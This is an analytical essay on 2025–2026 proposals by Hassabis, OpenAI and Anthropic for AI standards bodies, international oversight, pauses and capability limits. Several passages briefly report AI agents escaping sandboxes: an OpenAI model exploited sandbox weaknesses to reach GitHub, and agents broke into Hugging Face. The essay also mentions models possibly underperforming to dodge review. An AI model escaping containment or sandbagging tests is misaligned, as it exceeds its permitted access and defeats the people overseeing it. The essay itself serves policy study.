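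## Demis Hassabis: from a CERN for AI to a US standards body

Demis Hassabis has talked about a CERN for AI since 2023, but his most detailed plan, which he proposed in July 2026, is for the US to set up a body to test advanced models before their release. It would be modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

### The CERN idea in interviews

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world could not afford to respond to AI as slowly as it had to climate change. According to the extracts in OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*, he wanted governments to start with a scientific panel like the IPCC. He hoped they would eventually add "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", which would do research internationally, and "maybe" one day an equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things".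 Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* noted his caution that none of these precedents applied directly to AI.

Hassabis had just warned against delay, but he put the auditors last and gave no date for them. A laboratory that only studied safety would not have constrained DeepMind much either.

By 2025 Hassabis seemed to want something larger. Ibon (2025), in *AGI by 2035?*, reported that he was calling for a CERN-style international research hub for AGI and a body like the IAEA to monitor and control development. Ibon paraphrased Hassabis rather than quoting him, so the exact scope is uncertain. If the summary is right, the proposed laboratory's focus had changed from AI safety to AGI itself, which DeepMind was founded to build.

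He was vaguer in two longer interviews that year. At the Paris AI summit in February, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete. The US and the UK had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, and Hassabis compared the situation to the world's poor record on climate. He thought governments, companies, academics and civil society would all need to take part, but Axios reported that he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

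In an April interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. Hassabis answered that it was international standards and cooperation, between companies and researchers as well as countries, during the "final steps of AGI". He thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. The standards would cover how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them, but he named no institution to write them. In June he called such cooperation necessary but "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025).

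In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to a passage from Robert Wright's newsletter that *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He said it had always been his "dream" that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near, and that he envisioned a CERN for AI.

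Hassabis's offer to stop once every competitor has agreed to stop does not commit him to anything until they agree. This is still reasonable, since a laboratory that paused alone would probably lose its lead without slowing its competitors. But Hassabis did not offer to organise the agreement that his answer depended on.

The CERN idea left open who would join, what would happen to the companies' own laboratories, and who would own the results. Hassabis wanted wide participation but named no countries, so it is unclear whether he expected China to join. "Collaborate" could mean that DeepMind and its rivals would merge their frontier research, or that each would lend a few scientists to a joint project and continue its own research.

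Ownership is the hardest of the three. CERN publishes its results, but Hassabis told Axios that open-source AI made it harder to stop "bad actors" from using powerful systems to do harm. If a joint laboratory kept its best models secret for that reason, its members would have to agree on who could use them and who could profit from them.

Hassabis also cannot give DeepMind away, because Google bought it in 2014. Perrigo observed that Google has leverage over him because AGI will need computing power that only a few technology giants possess. As part of the sale, Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It has since dropped that promise and sells services that include DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the US and Israel. Hassabis denied having compromised, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory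 of democratic values for granted. CERN's Convention excludes work for military requirements, so a laboratory under the same rule could not provide some of the services Google now sells.

### The July 2026 framework

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably "only a few short years away". He described an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which developers were advancing the technology faster than anyone could understand it. He did not mention CERN or the IAEA. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had by then spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials, and he wanted the new body to be operating by the end of the year.

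His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation funded by the industry. It sets and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding for the AI body too, because it would need to hire world-class specialists and run large-scale tests. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board. They would include Turing Award winners and sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source AI.

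The body would cover only "Frontier-class" models, which it would identify by their scores on a regularly updated set of capability benchmarks. Any organisation with such a model would count as a "Frontier Lab", and everyone else, including startups and universities with weaker models, would be exempt. The framework could apply to open and closed models from any country.

Scores are a better guide to danger than computing power because they would also catch the small but dangerous models that Altman had worried about at Brookings. But nobody can score a model until it is trained, so the body could not use this threshold to find dangerous projects early. Developers might also make a model underperform to escape review. Hassabis expected the opposite because he thought laboratories would want the prestige of the frontier label.

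At first, laboratories would voluntarily share each frontier model for review "up to 30 days before release". This is a maximum, so a company could share a model a week before launch and still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much firmer commitment than Hassabis made.

The reviewers would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious threats. Where national security was at stake, they would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. They could check agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. They would also check that developers followed good practice, such as watermarking AI-generated images and having models write out their reasoning in words people can read. If serious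 vulnerabilities were found after release, the developer would work with the standards body to fix them.

Hassabis wanted to update the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and to retire those that had become too easy. The laboratories would initially help write them. But a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer, so the body would eventually write its own "held-out" tests, which the companies would not see in advance. The body could also encourage outside auditors to help with assessments.

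Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the framework could quickly become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, by what date, or what result would count as a pass. A benchmark can measure how much a model helps an attacker break into a computer network, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much and whether a developer's safeguards make up for it.

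Hassabis mentioned the body's greatest power only briefly. If the situation were serious enough, its work could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". FINRA offers no precedent for this, because slowing the growth of stockbroking is not part of its job. Hassabis did not say what evidence would justify a slowdown, how long it could last or whether a company could refuse. At Davos he had answered a question about a pause that every major company in the world would join, whereas the US body could coordinate only participating laboratories.

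Hassabis relied on encouragement to get Frontier Labs to do the rest: publish model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits), maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff, and spend enough on safety research. He did not say how much spending would be enough.

### Why the US would go first

In the essay, Hassabis wrote that the US was well placed to take the first step because of its "economic and technical standing". A rule about the US market would also reach foreign developers who wanted American customers, without a treaty.

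Time was another reason. He told Axios that the cyber risks of current AI were "warning shots", and that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controlled could have the same abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. An international agreement could easily take longer than that to negotiate.

The US government had also begun to intervene without a settled procedure. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at launch only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". His framework would give companies a known procedure and a time limit, which would be good for both business and safety.

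The US effort would then be a "strong starting point" for shared international standards. Hassabis hoped it would "ideally" prompt the rest of the world to agree on how to manage the worst risks while giving everyone access to AI's benefits. Seventeen months earlier, he had warned that rules had to be international, or nations would compete. The essay did not explain how a national body would avoid that problem, and it was almost as vague about how US rules would lead to international ones as he had been about the CERN idea. His experience in Paris may have persuaded him that a national body was the most anyone could get.

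### What the framework left out of the CERN idea

The framework is far more useful to a government than anything Hassabis had said about CERN. It includes a source of money, a test for who falls under it and a sequence of steps, so officials could start to draft a law or an order from it. But the standards body would leave research with the companies and examine each model shortly before it went on sale, while a joint laboratory for AGI would bring competing researchers into one project. The race that Hassabis blamed for the danger would therefore continue unless the body used its power to slow everyone down.

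A test before release also comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside a laboratory. A week after the essay, Kahn reported on an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment without access to the wider internet. The model had instructions to post its results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so it spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox and used them to get out. OpenAI was running the model only for internal testing, so Hassabis's framework would not yet have required the company to show it to anyone.

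In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed as a remedy that companies commit money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased internal systems. This would bring the body closer to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit plants while they are running. The July plan had called for less from the companies.

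Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) contrasted his essay with "Plan A", a recent blueprint by influential researchers who wanted countries to coordinate to delay superintelligence. Hassabis's framework included delay only as a reserve power.

### Praise from rivals

Kahn's list of the framework's supporters included Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman called the framework "thoughtful". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control very powerful AI, also called the framework "thoughtful" and considered it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, had generally opposed anything resembling a licence for AI models, but he thought this idea had merit.

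Sacks preferred Hassabis's proposed body to direct government regulation of frontier AI, and other supporters may have made the same comparison. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft in the US, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's plan would start as voluntary and give the companies seats on the board. It is hard to tell from the word "thoughtful" which parts of the plan a rival would accept. Rivals had most reason to disagree about the slowdown power.

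Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the new body, as it oversees FINRA.

### Independence and money

Kahn pointed out that FINRA is a controversial model. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply with the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

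Hassabis's answer was to give the board an independent majority. But FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, and Nguyen and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest can still arise as the people in the public seats change. They compared industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. They argued that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of their money should go toward deciding what "safe" means and that institutions with a record of serving the public should carry out the evaluations.

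This is a more convincing safeguard than eminent board members. It is also less convenient than Hassabis's plan, because someone other than the industry would have to pay for the standards. In July 2026 the government looked like an uncertain alternative. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, had just lost its director after about three months, and Kahn wrote that it was believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

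The body would also hold kinds of secrets that FINRA never has. Nguyen and colleagues expected its findings to include information important to national security, and thought its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. It might stop serving the public if intelligence agencies took over too much of its work, but if they were too little involved, the US might learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. They proposed publishing unclassified ratings, giving detailed findings to the laboratory concerned and classifying only the most sensitive details. These rules would be in place before the body found any secrets.

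They also doubted that the science was ready. Benchmarks become too easy, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate issued in March may be wrong by June because the company has changed the model. They recommended certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead of certifying one model on one day. Hassabis's quarterly updates would keep the test questions fresh, but they would not show whether a model that had already passed was still safe months later.

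### Legal authority

A standards body can operate voluntarily without a law, but it needs one to keep models off the market. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with clear legal authority to delegate duties to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. This helps explain why the administration considered putting a financial regulator in charge of AI testing. But Congress gave the SEC that authority for the securities business, and it is far from clear that it could cover testing whether chatbots can help people make biological weapons.

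US law also requires almost every securities firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, and expulsion can put a broker out of business. No equivalent law covers AI developers. Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis's promise that formal rules "could quickly follow" was much less specific than the roadmap Bengio wanted.

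The best defence of Hassabis's plan is that it may be politically feasible. Kahn noted that the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime but might accept a body that was at arm's length from the government, funded by the companies and voluntary at first. He doubted that FINRA was the right model for either national or international rules, but thought it might be the closest thing available under that administration.

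### Why China would comply

A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests once they were compulsory. Other governments might rely on the results too, much as many of the world's drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration. Kahn considered this possible but pointed out that a government developing a model for its own military would not care about the US market. Such a model could endanger people everywhere even if it were never sold.

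Open models are another gap. Hassabis wanted the framework to cover them, but a developer in China that sells nothing in the US could still post a model's weights online for Americans to download. He had warned that dangerous open-source models might soon be beyond any government's control, which is a strong reason to act quickly but also a reason not to rely on market access.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Chinese President Xi Jinping argued that AI should develop through global collaboration rather than under one country's dominance, as Kahn reported. Xi offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations and promoted China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A developing country could therefore accept Chinese models and training instead of relying on an American industry body's certification.

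US allies might not welcome the certificate either. Nguyen and colleagues expected officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They suggested reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Hassabis had briefed European officials, but his plan for the board gave foreign governments no seats.

### The industry goes ahead alone

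OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a safety standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 13 September the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Two days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

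Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more, according to 李's report for a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

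The companies decided to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how laboratories should carry out promises they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as Hassabis had proposed, or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources.

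Its possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

The companies still cited FINRA as their model, but their authority had no law or federal supervisor behind it, which was the part of the model that Hassabis's critics most wanted to strengthen. Stan reported that the authority's enforcement powers were undecided. Without that backing, it could punish a laboratory only in ways the laboratory had agreed to in advance. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face its first round of assessments.

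Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already set up an industry group for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the new authority and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation.

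## OpenAI's 2026 proposals for a US-led international body

By the spring of 2025 Altman had given up on a national licensing agency, but in 2026 he and his colleagues revived the international part of their old plan. Between February and the end of November, OpenAI made at least seven public statements about global oversight of AI. It usually wanted the US to lead, but was less consistent about whether China should join, whether anyone should be able to slow AI development, and whether a new organisation was needed.

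### New Delhi and Washington, February to May

On 19 February Altman spoke in New Delhi at the AI Impact Summit, the fourth of the annual meetings that began at Bletchley Park. He said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This was slightly weaker than his position in 2023, when he and his co-founders thought the world was "likely" to need one eventually. The founders had spoken then of ten years, but Altman now thought early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He also thought that by the end of 2028 data centres could contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them.

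In the speech covered by Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), Altman used the word "urgently" about regulation and safeguards in general, so the headline makes him sound more insistent about an international body than he was. He did add one requirement, that the body be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances". The IAEA is a poor model for that, as its long dispute with Iran shows.

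Altman also warned that "centralization of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin". For the rest of the year, however, OpenAI asked for arrangements led by the United States, where it and its main rivals are based.

On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member. He said the body could resemble the IAEA, to which China belongs, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

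Lehane also suggested that the US could start by connecting CAISI, its testing unit, with the AI safety institutes that other governments were creating. This was more practical than anything in the 2023 post, because governments would not have to found a new organisation. But OpenAI's agreement with CAISI is voluntary, as its *Public policy agenda* acknowledges, and linking these institutes would not give any of them a right to inspect a company that refused.

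In Washington, OpenAI had already floated the idea of linking the institutes, though White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. The company was proposing a safety body that would include China while also complaining, along with Anthropic, that Chinese developers used the outputs of American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer safeguards. The US and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA, so there is a precedent for such an arrangement, but members of the proposed body would start with little trust in one another.

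### The June plan: a brake and an accelerator

On 8 June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a company plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. In their view, companies and countries found it hard to escape the incentives to compete, so the organisation should allow the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed" so that safety research and society's defences could catch up.

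This was the strongest power OpenAI had suggested since its 2023 idea of a yearly cap on capability growth. The wording was loose, since an organisation could "make it possible" to slow down by ordering laboratories to stop or merely by giving governments somewhere to discuss it. Altman and Pachocki did not say who would decide that a slowdown was needed.

In the same document, they listed OpenAI's three main goals. The first was to build an automated AI researcher. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The other two goals were to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

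The call for a slowdown "sits somewhat awkwardly" beside these ambitions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The article also notes that OpenAI had softened its research goal. In October 2025 the company wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but by June it was describing AI systems working "in tandem" with people. The Decoder could not tell whether OpenAI had changed its mind for technical or social reasons.

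Altman and Pachocki justified automating research by pointing to the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They believed their researchers would need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. If they are right, a company that refused to automate its research would never make its most powerful systems safe, even if it built them slowly.

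This is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify all of OpenAI's plan. An automated researcher that can test ideas about alignment can also test ideas for making models more capable, and Altman and Pachocki reserved none of its time for alignment. In September Lehane said OpenAI wanted automated researchers to advance "both deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. Whether automation makes AI safer therefore depends on how the company divides the work and which kind of research is easier to automate. Progress in capability is usually easier to measure, so capability research may well be easier to automate.

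A company can consistently move fast while asking for a rule that would slow everyone, but OpenAI's timing is a problem. It was aiming to reach its research goal by March 2028, then 21 months away, but gave no date for the organisation beyond the word "ultimately". The IAEA's Statute came into force three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. If research by AI is about to set the pace of development, the means of slowing it down would have to exist first, or at least arrive at about the same time.

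### July: access in return for following the rules

Altman floated a US-led forum at a G7 lunch in France on 17 June, according to *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (Semafor, 2026). He described it in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE reported that its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. The forum would set accepted standards, analyse AI's capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". It would also be a "governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

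This was the first time OpenAI had offered governments something concrete in exchange for joining. A government that wanted its companies and hospitals to use the best American models would have a reason to accept the forum's standards, and could lose access to them if it broke those standards.

The IAEA began with a similar exchange, in which states accepted inspection in return for nuclear help, and it could end that help if a state broke its promises. Altman's forum could apply the same penalty much faster. Nobody can switch off a reactor from abroad, but most customers use the leading American models on the developer's own computers, so the developer can cut them off at once. The US government's June order against Anthropic had shown that the government could force a developer to cut off access.

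But under the nuclear bargain, the states that received uranium accepted inspections, and they were the ones that might misuse it. The unsafe racing that Altman described in the Financial Times comes from the laboratories that supply AI, which already have their own models. Offering France or Kenya access to its models gives OpenAI no new reason to test them for longer. For the forum to have power over the laboratories, its members would have to do more, such as agree to buy only from developers that met the standards, or pass laws that bound the developers.

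Access is also least valuable to the countries whose membership matters most, such as China, whose developers make strong models of their own, many of which anyone can download. The IAEA had the same weakness with states that already had nuclear weapons. Access will also lose value over time. Lehane wrote in September that models from around the world, including open ones, "will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available". By the time a forum had agreed on its rules, a country might be able to download a model nearly as good as those on offer without joining.

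The offer also conflicts with OpenAI's promises to individuals. In the same article Altman wrote that "everyone on Earth should benefit from this technology", and three weeks earlier he had wanted everyone to have a personal AGI. Access works as leverage only if the forum withholds it from somebody. The people who lost it would include ordinary users whose governments had refused to join, and those users might have had no say in the decision. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the offer, because it sells the access and each new member could be a new market.

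Altman named the IAEA, global aviation rules and international financial standards as models. SiliconANGLE called enforcement "the open question", since inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. A day earlier, the Brookings Institution's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had advised governments to accept the companies' offer on condition that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the results could be enforced.

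Altman seemed to want elected politicians in charge. The Rundown AI quoted this sentence from the Financial Times article: "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". He did not explain how voters in one country could hold an international forum to account, and it is difficult to see what say the Chinese government would have under this principle.

OpenAI based its case for American leadership partly on resources the US government already had. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* described access to classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers as things "no private company can replicate". These are good reasons for the US to test dangerous models, but weaker reasons for other countries to trust the results, because much of the evidence would be secret.

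### September: standards without an authority

Lehane returned to the subject on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open* (2026), a post mostly about US law. The last of its four commitments was to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring what AI can do, managing risk, keeping humans in control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. The post was clearer than the June plan about which goal should take priority. He wrote that safety should come first if a laboratory could not meet a safety standard without slowing the growth of capability.

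Lehane did not call for an international organisation, however. He would accept separate but compatible national rules, and said the US needed "credible standards at home" before it could lead abroad. Altman had also told the Senate in 2023 that domestic standards should come first. Unlike Altman then, Lehane wanted the domestic rules to be mandatory, after a period in which Altman had asked Congress not to slow the industry down.

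Twelve days later, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. It called on the US to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. OpenAI said this was not yet happening in a fully autonomous form and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. If done carelessly, it could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood.

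The mechanism was Lehane's idea from May, in more detail. Governments would build on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, with CAISI and national industry bodies organising the work, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported. They would consult independent experts, academics, and developers of both open and closed models. The standards would cover three subjects:

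- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company happens without people
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

The third subject would fill a gap in Hassabis's framework, which examined models shortly before release. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an official, that OpenAI wanted international standards for incidents both during testing and in the outside world. OpenAI cited its own agents' break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a preview of what badly managed self-improvement might bring.

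OpenAI said that the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. Unlike the authority that OpenAI's founders wanted in 2023, the September standards would not have given other countries the power to audit the company or restrict its products.

The company may have concluded that the White House would accept nothing stronger. The design is also defensible, because aviation and finance both have shared technical standards that national authorities enforce. But airlines want to fly to other countries, and they can lose that right if their own country's safety standards are too low. Other countries have no similar right to withhold from a laboratory that trains a dangerous model for its own use.

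Optional standards also do little about the competition that Altman and Pachocki complained of in June. Countries could take part without adopting any limits, and those that adopted strict ones would fall behind. Lehane had said on 9 September that governments should share safety bars for slowing or stopping development, but if the standards are optional, any government could ignore those bars.

### November: limits on how far AI exceeds people

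In the autumn, OpenAI used another policy paper, on cybersecurity, to promise concrete proposals "soon" for what it called pacing the frontier. These would combine collective action by the leading laboratories with government measures to encourage international collaboration, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They thought it essential to keep building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence became "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman said they would rather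 never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

To measure progress they proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had suggested it a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in place i, then

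perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were one in five, the perplexity would be 5. Lower scores are better.

Perplexity has an advantage as a basis for limits because it falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data. A laboratory can therefore estimate a large model's score before training it, while most capability tests give results only after training.

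A perplexity score also depends on which text the model has to predict and how the developer divides it into tokens, so rival companies would need a common test that none of their models had seen in training. A developer can also make a model far better at carrying out tasks, by training it further or giving it tools, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. And language models already predict text much better than people do. A perplexity score can show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of a person, which is what the limits are supposed to control.

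The laboratories would agree on the limits, although Altman and Brockman also thought society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. The 2023 version of the cap included a new organisation but did not specify a measure. The 2026 version added a measure, but no international authority would back the agreement.

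The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). That is a bit too dismissive, because a limit that rises over time can still stop a laboratory today. Whether it does depends on who decides when to raise it. If the developers decide, each will be tempted to judge its own safeguards sufficient when its next model is ready.

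Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman, the head of one of the largest AI laboratories, for worrying about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." But OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that without shared rules the cautious laboratories would be left behind. The pause shows that a laboratory can stop alone for a while, and it is decent evidence that OpenAI would benefit from a rule that applied to its rivals.

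### Changes since 2023

| Proposal | Who leads | Who takes part | What triggers action | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' post, May 2023 | No named country | Any AI project above a threshold | Capability or resources such as computing power | No penalty named, though the authority is meant to cover everyone |
| Lehane, 13 May 2026 | US | Countries around the world, including China | Unspecified | Unspecified |
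| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | No named country | Leading AI efforts | A need for safety to catch up | Unspecified |
| Altman, 1 July | US | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Unspecified | No access through the forum |
| OpenAI, 21 September | US, through CAISI | Countries with safety institutes | Each government decides | No penalty |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | No one | AI laboratories | A capability threshold | Unspecified |

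The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 was supposed to oversee every sufficiently powerful project, whether or not its owners wanted to join. Most of the 2026 proposals are closer to clubs that governments choose to join. A club is easier to start because it needs only a few willing governments, which may be why OpenAI moved towards one. But the most dangerous project might belong to a non-member, and losing access to American models would not stop a country that could train its own.

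OpenAI's position on China changed even more often. Altman asked for Chinese help with safety rules in June 2023, but in July 2024 he cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for a US-led coalition, as Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2026 Lehane invited China to join. The Financial Times article stressed democratic institutions, and the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI named in September did not include China. That omission may mean little, because OpenAI never said that China could not join the network, but it did not repeat Lehane's invitation either.

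The September proposal came while Washington and Beijing were discussing a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), Gizmodo asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the US define global standards. OpenAI had said that the standards should not favour any particular country, but it wanted a unit of the US Commerce Department to organise the work.

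The two ways of treating China serve different purposes. A coalition that keeps the best models for its members is a way to compete with China and works better if China stays outside. An agreement to slow down works only if China joins or if its laboratories are too far behind to matter. If American laboratories stopped at a limit that Chinese laboratories ignored, they would face the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI complained about in November, and they would have to decide how long they could wait.

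## Anthropic's conditional pause and the Pacing the Frontier statement

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried for years about what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones held back. At first he wanted democracies to get so far ahead that they would not need China's agreement. By September 2026 he was asking developers to slow down and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The proposals he and Anthropic made during this period began with verification, because Anthropic thought a pause would mean little unless each laboratory could check that its rivals had stopped too. They did not name an international agency.

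### Staying ahead of China

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that led to the IAEA, but he did not propose inspections like the ones that came with that programme.

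He returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), arguing that stopping AI development was unworkable because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. But he thought that if democracies could hold China back for a few years by denying it chips, they could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully.

Anthropic had also promised, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, to pause or delay training on its own if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Firstpost reported that Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The research institute GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better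 than commitments the company would not follow in practice. That is probably right, but it will discourage anyone who hoped companies would restrain themselves.

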